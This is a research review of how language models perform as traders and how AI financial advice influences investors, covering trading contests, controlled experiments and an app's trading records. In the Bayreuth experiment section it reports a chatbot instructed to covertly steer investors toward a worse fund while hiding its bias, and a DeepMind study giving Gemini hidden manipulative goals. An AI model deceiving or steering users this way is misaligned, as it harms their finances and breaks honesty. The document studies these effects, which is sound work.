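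### Alpha Arena

Chen and Pu asked only for scores and chose the trading rule themselves. In Alpha Arena, a public contest run by the startup Nof1, each model gets real money and trades without human help, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

The first contest ended on 3 November 2025, after just over two weeks. Six models started with $10,000 each and traded six cryptocurrencies. Every three minutes, each model received market prices and the state of its account, but no news, and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as testing whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance.

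Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost heavily. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that GPT-5 lost 63% of its money, while ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports 59%. Their figures for the other losing models also differ, but both sets give a combined loss of between 28% and 30% for the six models.

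A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money. For *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) wrote a program that traded the same currencies at random, with similar leverage (borrowing to enlarge a bet) and frequency. About 10% of its runs did as well as the leading model had by then. If one random trader has a 10% chance of doing that well, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six independent ones will. The leaders lost most of their gains soon afterwards, and by the end Ross could not distinguish the models' results from random trading.

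The models may still have had skill, since even a very good trader's results would look random after two weeks. The trading fees are firmer evidence, because a model pays them whether it is lucky or not. Protos reports that Qwen paid $1,654 in fees (17% of its starting money) and Gemini paid $1,331 (13%). Nof1 found that costs dominated the results in early runs because the models kept taking tiny gains that the fees erased.

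Nof1's founder also admitted to Protos that language models don't handle long series of numbers well, and that the models in this contest received only such series. An investor who asks a chatbot about a company's accounts is giving it a very different task.

### Four contests with US shares

Nof1 then ran four contests with US technology shares. According to a Bloomberg story reprinted by ThinkAdvisor in May 2026, the models could use a variety of signals in one contest, had to trade defensively in another, could see how their rivals were doing in a third, and could use high leverage in the fourth. The contests appear to have taken place in 2025, since a student project, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, dates the official season to 20 November–3 December of that year. The eight models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.20,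 and each had $10,000 per contest.

The models lost about a third of the money overall and made a profit in only 6 of the 32 results. If each result were an independent coin toss, six or fewer profits would happen less than once in 3,000 tries. But all the models traded similar shares in the same two weeks. The formula for correlated voters extends to any number of results:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

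Assuming, for illustration, a correlation of 0.3 between results, 32 results provide about as much information as three independent ones. The contests are therefore good evidence that these models lost money in that fortnight, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform in another.

The number of trades varied widely. Grok 4.20, which had the best result in the contest where it was shown its rivals' performance, made 158 trades. Qwen, given the same prompt, made 1,418, or roughly 100 a day. If each trade had been for $5,000 and cost 0.05%, or $2.50, Grok would have paid $395 and Qwen $3,545, more than a third of its starting money.

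Given identical instructions, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini sometimes bet on falling ones, and Qwen used high leverage. Nof1's founder told Bloomberg that the models mistime their trades, choose the wrong amounts, and give the wrong weight to signals such as analysts' ratings. He concludes that a model needs a sophisticated system around it to have any chance of success. Nof1's business is a system for building AI trading agents, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the results of its contests support him.

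Results from other contests look similar. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two contests. The median is a better guide than the best model, which may just have been lucky.

Models did better on a narrower test run by Intelligent Alpha, a firm with its own AI-driven fund. It gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts and up to ten web searches, then asks them for predictions about earnings. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. This suggests some ability to analyse companies, although an investor gains nothing from a correct forecast if the share price already reflects it.

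In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a contest in which models would have web search and more reasoning time. At the end of November, Sina still described only two seasons. Alpha Arena's results therefore apply to 2025 models under tight restrictions, and today's models are considerably more capable.

### Ten models trading currencies

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports a test of somewhat newer models. In April 2026, researchers in Hong Kong gave ten models US$100,000 each to trade currencies, precious metals and the S&P index for six weeks. The models received the same live data, tools and leverage settings but chose their own strategies.

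Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to −15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2, though one passage in the announcement lists Kimi K2.5 as having the best return. DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Claude had some of the largest losses. Qwen, Kimi and Seed, the three most profitable models, each made between 500 and 800. GPT-5.4 took little risk and roughly broke even.

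A gap of 25 percentage points between the best and worst model looks large, but luck could easily produce it. Suppose a currency's returns have a standard deviation of 8% a year, and every model trades it with three times leverage. The standard deviation over six weeks is then

$$3 \times 8\% \times \sqrt{6/52} \approx 8.2\%$$

Among ten traders with no skill, the best and the worst would finish about 25 points apart on average.

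HKU Business School notes that models which excel at reasoning or programming didn't necessarily trade best, and concludes that ordinary benchmarks are no longer enough to evaluate AI. That may be right, but luck alone would also have made the trading ranking differ from the benchmark rankings. DeepSeek came last in this test, but a different version of it was one of only two models to make a profit in the crypto contest. The researchers caution against reading the results as a measure of long-term ability, and they plan a longer test.

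### When three models agree

The models in Alpha Arena made very different decisions, while the three in Zhang's records nearly always agreed when they all made a call. Part of the difference is due to the tasks. Zhang's models only had to give an opinion on a share, but those in Alpha Arena also chose when to trade, how much to trade and how much to borrow.

Zhang's agreement figures cover only the 189 times that all three models made a call on the same share on the same day. In total, Claude made 1,109 Buy or Sell calls, DeepSeek 746 and Gemini 685. The models may have disagreed on many of the occasions left out, when at least one of them made no call.

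Zhang's error correlation of 0.96 can't show that the models made the same mistake in their reasoning. If three models all rate a share Buy, they will all be right or all be wrong, whatever their reasons. Three investors who bought the same share after separate research would also have perfectly correlated results.

Their optimism is easier to establish. Only 1.8% of Claude's calls were Sells, compared with 8.5% for Gemini and 27.5% for DeepSeek. Claude's accuracy therefore depended mostly on how many shares rose. In calm periods, 53.2% of the shares rose over roughly the next month, and Claude was right 48.1% of the time. After the market had fallen, 61.9% rose, and Claude was right 62.8% of the time. An investor who looked only at Claude's record after a fall would greatly overestimate its skill.

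DeepSeek's Sells may contain some information. When they made up a larger share of its calls, the Nasdaq-100 tended to do worse over the following month (t = −2.11). But Zhang ran six such tests, and even if none of the effects were real, at least one test would look significant about a quarter of the time.

### Why two ways of scoring disagree

Zhang's trading rule, which buys on the models' combined calls and sells on DeepSeek's Sell calls, has a beta of 0.69 when scored by call but 1.63 when scored as a portfolio. The difference comes from how each method treats a Sell. If DeepSeek issues a Sell and the share then falls by 15%, scoring by call credits the rule with a 15% gain, as if it had bet on the fall. But a portfolio that owned the share and sold it would only avoid the loss, and then hold cash.

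In the scores for single calls, Sells therefore have a strongly negative beta, which cancels much of the Buys' positive beta. This makes the rule look cautious, although the money it invested was in volatile technology shares. An investor needs the portfolio figure to know how much they could lose.

A portfolio can also lose money despite a high alpha. The source of the rule's Buys, which never sells, had an alpha of 51% a year but lost $2.37 million on purchases of $57.5 million. Zhang's regression gives every day the same weight, however much money is in the portfolio. A fund that earns 20% on $1 million in one period and loses 10% on $10 million in the next has an average return of +5%, but its investors have lost $800,000.

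The full trading rule made a $4.99 million profit, but without Micron and AMD its alpha was −8% a year. To test whether picking those two was luck, Zhang kept the dates and amounts of the purchases but replaced the companies with random ones from the list. Only 1% of the random portfolios did as well. But the result was not significant for the 22 purchases made after Zhang fixed the rule on 26 July 2026.

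That later period ended in a sell-off, with Nvidia's shares falling by 47% and the Nasdaq-100 by about 20% between 7 October and 20 November. All 15 portfolios that Zhang simulated over the period lost money, including those that followed Zhang's own manual calls.

Over the whole test, a portfolio that bought $500,000 of shares on every Buy from Claude, and never sold, lost $63.9 million on purchases of $544.2 million. With at most five open purchases per company, and selling on a Sell from DeepSeek, it gained $1.5 million instead. These rules helped because the portfolio bought only $114.4 million of shares and had less money in those that kept falling. They didn't improve Claude's picks, since the alpha fell from 14% to 8% a year.

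## Experiments with people who receive AI advice

A poor recommendation does no harm if the investor recognises it as poor. To test whether people can recognise poor advice, researchers give them advice of known quality and record what they choose. The researchers can design the choice so that one option is right, so they don't have to wait years for market returns.

### Two funds and one right answer

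The clearest test is an online experiment from the University of Bayreuth, reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). It ran in April and May 2026 with 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 acted as investors and the others played an adviser or a bank.

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They chose a fixed amount, between 15 and 100 units, to put into an index fund every period. They then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

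$$\text{final value} = (\text{amount per period} - \text{commission}) \times (1 - \text{management fee}) \times \text{index growth}$$

Index growth is the same for both providers, so the other two factors decide which is better. Multiplying those factors for someone investing 100 units gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 for B. For someone investing 45 units, the results are 39.1 for A and 37.8 for B. A is better up to 66 units and B from 67 units, regardless of index growth or the investor's attitude to risk.

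Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Most of them seem to have just picked the fund with the lower percentage fee. When B was better, 87.7% chose correctly, but when A was better, only 28.1% did. These figures imply that B was better for about 60% of the unaided investors, so always choosing B would have been correct nearly as often.

Other investors could exchange up to ten messages with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which was told the fees and the amount invested. For each investor, Greubel and colleagues randomly picked a fund for the chatbot to promote. They told it to steer the investor subtly and never to admit that it favoured a provider. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its arguments for the worse fund were imitated analysis, produced on instruction.

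In other groups, the adviser was another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. The table gives the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
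| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Lay advisers had clearly smaller effects. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors had a professional adviser, and when both promoted the worse fund, the difference between professionals and the chatbot could have been due to chance.

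Investors who did poorly on their own gained the most from good advice. When A was better, their success rate rose from 28.1% to 74.4% if the neutral chatbot promoted A. But bad advice misled investors who would have done well on their own. When B was better, their success rate fell from 87.7% to 48.4% if the neutral chatbot promoted A.

### Recognising bad advice

Investors did notice a slight difference in quality, giving the neutral chatbot an average satisfaction score of 4.08 on a five-point scale when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that a firm could review its chatbot's advice when satisfaction is unusually low. But 3.75 is still a favourable score, and a firm would need many ratings to detect such a small difference.

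*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with chatbots that weren't trying to mislead anyone. Participants made better decisions with an adviser that took account of their preferences, as long as it had understood them correctly. However, they couldn't distinguish it from an adviser that ignored their preferences, so someone choosing between two chatbots could easily keep using the worse one.

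In the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, Canadians divided a hypothetical $20,000 among shares, bonds and cash after seeing a sound or unsound suggestion. The commission told them the suggestion came from a human, an AI tool, or a human using an AI tool. People followed the suggestion most closely when they were told it came from a human using AI, but the differences between the three sources could have been due to chance.

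The first round of this experiment also shows how hard it is to measure whether people follow advice. Participants stayed closer to the unsound suggestion than to the sound one, but only because the unsound one recommended 20% in cash, roughly what they wanted anyway. The commission therefore had to run a second round, in which both suggestions had the same cash share and one group received no advice.

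### A disclosed conflict of interest

Greubel and colleagues used the bank's chatbot to test whether investors become more cautious when told that an adviser has something to gain. They told investors that a participant representing the bank would receive a bonus depending on which provider the investors chose. The warning made no significant difference, whichever fund the chatbot promoted.

The warning was rather vague, though. Investors didn't know how large the bonus was or which choice would trigger it, and a notice that the bank earned more from the recommended fund might have worked better. Some investors may have chosen the recommended fund to help a stranger earn the bonus, since a wrong choice cost them very little. If so, their choices would have hidden some of the distrust that the warning caused.

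A clearer warning may not work either. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which chatbots persuaded people to choose sponsored products. Explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. An investor who knows that an adviser is biased still has to work out which fund is better, and most investors in the Bayreuth experiment probably couldn't.

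Greubel and colleagues therefore propose that firms check the recommendations themselves. If two available products offer the same benefits and one always costs more, the firm shouldn't recommend the more expensive one without recording a reason specific to the client. This rule would catch the worse fund in their experiment. It wouldn't help with most stock picks, because shares in two companies are never equivalent investments that differ only in price.

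### Whether the arguments made the difference

Greubel and colleagues analysed the conversations to find out why the chatbot influenced people more than human advisers did. Most investors sent only one message, and the number of messages was about the same with a human, so longer conversations don't explain the difference. Both kinds of adviser usually made a clear recommendation and discussed fees, though the chatbot mentioned fees more often (90.8% of conversations, against 80.5%). Neither the kinds of argument nor standard measures of language, such as tone and readability, explained the chatbot's greater influence.

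The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser was, from 1 to 9. The chatbot averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Each extra rating point was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund, so the difference in ratings corresponds to about 10 percentage points. Adjusting for the ratings reduced the chatbot's advantage from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, which could be due to chance. When the adjustment also included the language measures, a statistically significant advantage of 6.3 percentage points remained.

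This suggests that better arguments were part of the reason. The same model wrote the chatbot's advice and rated it, so the ratings may have been biased towards its own style, although Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Investors also knew whether they were talking to an AI, and some may have trusted an AI more with a calculation. Greubel and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate these explanations.

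In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied persuasion with 10,101 people in the US, Britain and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about finance, health or public policy. In some conversations they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as exploiting a person's biases. Overall, the model could change what people believed and did, but the frequency of manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict its success. Checking only for manipulative language could therefore miss a chatbot that persuades with ordinary, one-sided arguments.

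None of the Bayreuth groups received a bare recommendation, such as "Choose provider A", so the experiment can't show how much the reasons added. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 400 South Korean employees who manage their own workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise the division. Some saw a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and others a cautious one from GPT-4o, although both models received the same information. Half the participants also saw a paragraph explaining the recommendation.

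About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation put 80% into risky products and the other 40%, the two groups would end up about 15 percentage points apart. Most participants (81%) changed their portfolios, typically moving about halfway towards the advice. This changed how much risk they took but didn't detectably improve their return for that risk.

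The explanation had no detectable effect. An AI's recommendation can evidently influence people without any argument. But Choi and colleagues tested a fixed paragraph, and a chatbot that answers each person's questions might persuade more of them. Testing the Bayreuth chatbot with and without its reasons would show how much the reasons matter.

### The same facts in different words

Experiments that change only the fluency, confidence or length of financial advice are rare, and the closest ones measure opinions and intentions more than actual choices.

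The best evidence that easy prose attracts investors comes from experiments with fund summaries. *How AI-generated plain English changes investor interest in mutual funds* (Dolan, 2026) describes two by Gong and Müller of the Technical University of Munich. In the main experiment, in December 2025, 314 people read AI-written summaries of funds' official documents. Some summaries used everyday language, while others had the same length and structure but kept the professional terms. Everyday language raised readers' combined rating of the text's accessibility by about 11% and made them 10% more likely to say they would invest. The effect was similar for novices and people who knew a lot about finance.

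The funds were the same in both versions, so the wording alone made them more attractive. People weren't necessarily wrong to respond to it, since a cautious person may avoid a good fund because they can't understand its description. But Gong and Müller measured how well people felt they understood the text, and asking them to work out the fees would be a better test. It would also matter whether plain language increased interest in good funds more than in bad ones, because an equal increase would benefit sales more than investors.

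People can also trust advice less when it is written in an AI style. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 Americans to rate personal finance advice. They kept the facts, figures and recommendation the same but wrote each piece in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum. People rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. The differences were small to moderate, at most 0.47 standard deviations.

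Correct labels changed these ratings very little. When Kapadia and colleagues labelled the AI-style advice as coming from a planner or a forum, people thought it was better overall and more suited to the situation. A company could therefore make its chatbot's advice more appealing, without improving it, by hiding its source or copying a planner's style. However, Kapadia and colleagues wrote the samples themselves, and current chatbots can imitate a planner if asked.

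Experiments outside finance have tested length and confidence more directly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the answers more accurately when the wording reflected the model's own confidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. With an explanation and no sources, people were right 78.2% of the time when the model was right and 17.2% of the time when it was wrong.

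Other results are weaker. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adding an explanation left people's confidence unchanged, but they were about a quarter of a point more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI was more certain. This suggests that a chatbot's unjustified certainty may harm investors more than its polished style does, but researchers would need to test that with financial advice.

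### A chatbot, a search engine or neither

In most of these experiments, researchers give people the advice, while ordinary users choose their own questions. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment for the SAFE finance institute in Frankfurt in which 374 people did their own research. One group could use a chatbot, another could use a search engine, and a third received no further information.

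Participants first chose an ordinary index-type fund, a similar fund that selects companies on environmental and social grounds, or cash, knowing only the investments' names. They could then use their assigned source and change their choice. The chatbot was Gemini 2.0 Flash, presented without its name, according to LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*. People who chose cash kept their starting money, while the others gained or lost with their fund.

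People with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested than those in either other group. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 125 people. With rates near 50%, a difference between two groups of that size would need to be about 12 percentage points to be significant, so the effect was probably large, although small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

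The chatbot also seems to have made investing feel easier and people more confident in their choices. This could help savers who avoid shares only because they find investing intimidating. But people can feel more confident without understanding the funds better, and someone who will need their money next month may be right to stay in cash.

Damm and colleagues also induced beliefs in participants and found that access to a chatbot let them confirm and strengthen those beliefs. This differs from a model's tendency to agree with its user, because people can get confirmation even from an unbiased chatbot if they ask for it. For example, someone who believes that green funds earn more can ask for five reasons why they do. Each reason may be true, but the user doesn't see the reasons against. Asking for the best case against an investment would help, but people who want confirmation are the least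 likely to do so.

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed to argue people out of financial misconceptions. One misconception was "Better-run companies are always better stocks to buy", which 67 participants rated at an average of 55 on a scale from −100 (false) to 100 (true). That belief ignores the price of the shares, which was Damodaran's point about a great company at the wrong price.

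The chatbot had instructions to persuade people of the opposite of what they believed, but the opposite of a misconception can also be wrong. For example, it is wrong to think that shares that pay dividends are always better investments than shares that don't, or that they are always worse. As at Bayreuth, someone else chose the conclusion in advance, so the value of the conversation depends on whether that conclusion was correct.

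### Trust in AI forecasts

People can trust a forecast less when they are told it came from AI. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* describes experiments by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi with 3,600 Americans. The forecast was always that the S&P 500 would return 5% over twelve months, and only its stated source changed. People were most likely to believe human analysts, followed by analysts using AI, and then AI alone. Naming ChatGPT as the source didn't increase trust and may have reduced it.

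Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to AI forecasts. Verdickt suggests that men may be more sceptical because they are overconfident about their own financial abilities. The overall preference for humans partly reflects Goldman Sachs's reputation, since the human analysts worked there and most of the comparisons used an unnamed AI model. The preference might have been weaker if the human analysts had been unknown.

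This scepticism is consistent with the Bayreuth results. Nobody can check a twelve-month forecast when it is made, so its source is one of the few clues to its quality. The Bayreuth chatbot, by contrast, discussed fees that investors could see and gave reasons that sounded relevant to their choice. Someone who says they distrust AI in general may still follow its advice when it gives a plausible answer to a specific question.

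People can also like a chatbot's advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they gave. Most people probably have their own views on giving to charity, but few have views on whether a 9% management fee is worse than a 6-unit commission, so advice may have the most influence on technical choices, where people are also least able to detect a mistake.

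### Small stakes and invented funds

The Bayreuth investors had very little money at risk. At the average return of the invented index, someone who invested all 100 units each period lost about 6 pence by choosing the worse fund, and nobody could lose more than 9 pence. Many people wouldn't bother to check a recommendation to save so little. With thousands of pounds at stake, they might compare the fees in a spreadsheet, ask a second adviser, or wait a day.

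Real decisions can also be harder. The experiment showed both fees on the screen, while a real investor may have to find them in separate documents and may not know that a cheaper fund exists. Small annual fees are easy to ignore, but an extra 0.5% a year reduces a lump sum's final value by about 14% over thirty years. People who have had months of useful answers from a chatbot may check its advice less than someone who uses it once.

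Greubel and colleagues instructed the model to promote the worse fund half the time, so the 29-point fall doesn't measure how often chatbots give bad advice. The same model nearly always chose the better fund when nobody told it what to promote. The result shows how much influence a firm could gain by instructing its chatbot to sell a particular product. A chatbot that recommends the worse product by mistake could mislead people in the same way, but it might express more doubt, and its effect could be smaller.

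Because of these limits, the researchers knew which choice was right and could assign good or bad advice at random. Ordinary market data allow neither. A person who follows a chatbot and loses money may have been unlucky, or might have made the same choice alone. Trading records show what people do with their own savings, but investors who choose to use an AI assistant may already differ from those who don't.

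## Trading records of investors who use an AI assistant

Baldinger's study of a wealth-management app is apparently the first to link investors' conversations with an AI to the trades they made afterwards. Once people started using the app's assistant, they bought more index funds and fewer individual stocks.

The app, Mezzi, serves private investors in the US. In November 2024 it added a chat assistant that runs on ChatGPT and Gemini. Customers connect their brokerage and retirement accounts, including accounts at other firms, so Baldinger could see several years of their trades and holdings. Baldinger also had about 70,000 pairs of questions and answers from the chat, and used a language model to label the content of each question and answer. Customers asked about particular securities, portfolio allocation, the performance of their holdings, retirement and taxes.

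Mezzi supplied the data with identifying details removed. Baldinger worked for the company as an unpaid contractor and has no financial interest in it. Gupta, whose newsletter describes many of the results, chairs Baldinger's doctoral committee, so he isn't an independent commentator.

### Comparing earlier and later adopters

Customers started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could estimate its effect by comparing those who had started with those who hadn't yet. Suppose Ana first uses it in March and Ben in September. Between winter and summer, index funds rise from 30% to 42% of Ana's new purchases and from 30% to 34% of Ben's. Ben hasn't used the assistant yet, so his rise of 4 percentage points shows what was happening anyway, perhaps because of market news. The other 8 points of Ana's rise are the estimated effect. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences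 design.

Baldinger estimates that investors who adopted the assistant shifted 7.6 percentage points of their new purchases from individual stocks to index funds. Gupta puts this at about 23% of index funds' average share before adoption, so that share rose from roughly 33% to roughly 41%. The shift appeared in the month of adoption, was still there nine months later, and also appeared in investors' holdings. Company-specific risk in their purchases fell by 11% to 14%, and the funds they bought charged lower fees.

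The method assumes that Ana and Ben would have changed in the same way without the assistant. Baldinger found no drift towards index funds before people adopted it, which supports the assumption. But someone who inherits money or decides to sort out a messy portfolio may start using the assistant and buy index funds in the same week. They might have bought the funds without the assistant, and their earlier trades would not show this.

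In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every question, to encourage it to recommend specific securities. The company reversed the change in January 2026. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying something rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points under the new instructions and fell by 8 points afterwards. Customers didn't choose when the instructions changed, so their own plans can't easily explain the pattern.

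This is good evidence that people acted on what the assistant told them, though the match isn't perfect. Recommendations rose by 15 points and then fell by 27, so if each one had the same influence, purchases should have fallen nearly twice as far as they rose. Many Americans also sell losing shares in December to reduce their tax bills and buy something else with the money, and any effect of that on purchases would fade in January too. Comparing the same weeks for customers who never used the assistant would help rule this out.

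### Did the assistant just agree with people?

Gupta's figures don't fit a chatbot that seems persuasive only because it approves what its users already intended to do. Investors asked about buying a fund in only 3.5% of their prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers, so at least four fifths of those recommendations went to people who hadn't asked about it. When investors named no stock or ticker symbol, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. Baldinger found the same preference for funds across topics, across models, and when comparing answers to the same investor.

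The 90% excludes prompts that named a stock, where agreement would do the most harm. Someone who asks whether to put a bonus into Palantir already has a plan the assistant can agree with, unlike someone who asks how to invest it. The figures don't show how often the assistant talked people out of such plans.

The fund recommendations were also very uniform. Gupta reports that 54% were for VTI, a Vanguard fund covering the whole US stock market, although VTI holds only 16% of the assets in its category. Gupta guesses that the models picked up this preference from Reddit, where Vanguard has many enthusiasts. If so, the models were repeating a popular opinion, though a sound one.

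### Which answers people acted on

Investors acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended buying. Some of them would have bought the same investment anyway, so the 36% overstates the assistant's influence. The effect of the changed instructions is a better measure of that influence.

People were more likely to act when the answer discussed their own holdings. For example, the assistant could point out that a customer who has owned Apple shares for 15 years also owns Apple through an S&P 500 fund. Other personal details, such as the user's preferences, had no detectable effect. This may explain why the fixed paragraph in the South Korean pension experiment made no difference. Newer models can use more of the portfolio data at once, and Gupta says this has strengthened the effect.

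This part of the study only shows an association. A person who asks what to do with 300 Apple shares will get an answer full of portfolio details, and is probably also closer to making a trade than someone who asks what a bond is. Mezzi could test how much the details matter by omitting portfolio data from a random selection of answers.

Tailored answers could sell a bad product just as well. According to 中金在线's *7万次对话实证研究* (2026), Baldinger stresses that the paper is more about how persuasive the models are than whether their influence is good. Baldinger also warns that investors could do worse if the model or the provider changed. The same article quotes Taha Choukhmane, who led the simulations of lifetime advice, on the risk that companies will try to get their own material into the training data. A provider can act much faster by rewriting its assistant's instructions. Mezzi changed what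 its customers bought within weeks this way, and the Bayreuth experiment suggests that many people wouldn't notice if a firm did this to promote an expensive fund.

### What better diversification is worth

Baldinger measures the benefit as a fall in return loss, which is the expected return an investor gives up by being poorly diversified, at a given level of risk. In a simple version, with both expected returns measured above the safe rate,

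$$\text{return loss} = \frac{\text{portfolio's standard deviation}}{\text{index's standard deviation}} \times \text{index's expected return} - \text{portfolio's expected return}$$

Suppose an index fund should earn 5% a year more than safe savings, with a standard deviation of 15%. An investor's portfolio has a beta of 1, so its expected return is the same, but events at single companies add separate risk with a standard deviation of 12%. The total is then

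$$\sqrt{15^2 + 12^2} = 19.2\%$$

An investor willing to take that much risk could borrow a little, buy more of the index fund, and expect 19.2/15 × 5% = 6.4%. The return loss is 1.4 percentage points a year.

Adopting the assistant reduced return loss by an average of 43 basis points, or $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio. For the less diversified portfolios, the reduction was 101 basis points, or $1,010. Gupta compares the average reduction to the gap between investors who are good with numbers and those who are bad with them.

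These are large improvements for a modest change in purchases. If a third of the example portfolio is already in index funds, and the investor moves another 7.6% of the portfolio there by selling the same fraction of each stock, company risk falls from 12% to 10.6%, and return loss falls by only about 27 basis points. The 7.6 points in the study also applied only to new purchases, which are usually a small part of what someone owns. Mezzi's customers therefore probably had more concentrated portfolios than this one, or also used the advice in other ways, such as selling a large holding.

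The 430 dollars is an expected gain that nobody has received yet, because return loss is calculated from expected returns and ignores how an investor's particular shares performed. For example, a customer who swapped Nvidia for an index fund in early October 2026 avoided much of a 47% fall, but the measure would have counted the swap as an equal improvement if Nvidia had doubled.

In *Mezzi CEO Says AI Wealth Advice Is Driving Real Investment Decisions* (Prior, 2026), Mezzi's chief executive, Manish Jain, says that about half of the members followed the AI's recommendations and that these improved risk-adjusted returns by roughly 15%. If shares earn 5 percentage points more than safe savings, a 15% improvement at the same risk is worth 75 basis points, well above Baldinger's average. Jain's figure may cover only the members who followed the advice, but he also has a product to sell, so Baldinger's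 figure is safer to rely on.

### How far the result carries

Mezzi's customers aren't typical chatbot users. According to Prior, most are between 40 and 70 and have a net worth of over a million dollars. They had also chosen a wealth-management service, which suggests that they were ready to take advice. Someone with 2,000 dollars in a trading app may want excitement more than diversification, and someone who already keeps everything in a broad index fund has almost nothing to gain from such advice.

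The assistant could also see each customer's whole portfolio. Users of an ordinary chatbot often describe only one holding, so it may never learn that they own Apple through three separate investments. Jain argues that general chatbots can't match Mezzi's tailored advice, and points out that Mezzi is a fiduciary, legally required to act in its clients' best interest. He has an interest in making that argument, but the evidence on tailored answers gives him some support. General chatbots probably do give similar basic advice, because GPT-5.2 also favoured diversified funds in simulations where ordinary Americans wrote the prompts.

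Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 private investors, analysed 40,000 questions that investors put to a chatbot, and found that people used AI mainly to gather and interpret financial or market data. A correct summary of an earnings report may help someone understand a company, but it also makes picking stocks easier. Baldinger names this as one way that AI could leave people less diversified. Investors who ask for stocks that will beat the market can expect the narrow selections of heavily publicised stocks that *AI managed household portfolios* recorded.

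The study also doesn't show that the assistant can analyse a company. "Buy VTI" is good advice for many people, and a model can give it without reading any company's accounts. VTI owns thousands of companies, which protects its buyers from mistakes about any one of them, whether the mistakes are their own or the assistant's. To judge the assistant as an analyst, Baldinger would have to compare the later returns of the individual stocks it recommended with those of the stocks its users chose themselves. The records might allow that comparison, but with only two years of data it would be hard to separate skill from luck.

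### When ChatGPT stops working

Mezzi's records cover one company's customers. Researchers have used ChatGPT's outages to study the whole market, since investors don't choose when outages happen. If trading falls when the chatbot is unavailable, some investors were presumably using it to decide what to trade.

In one such study, described by Singapore Management University, trading volume fell markedly, but only about 30 minutes after a ChatGPT outage began. The delay suggests that investors use ChatGPT for research and place their orders elsewhere. The fall was larger for companies that had released news shortly before or during the outage, and for those with more short-term institutional owners. Each trade also moved prices less during outages, a sign that fewer trades were based on new information.

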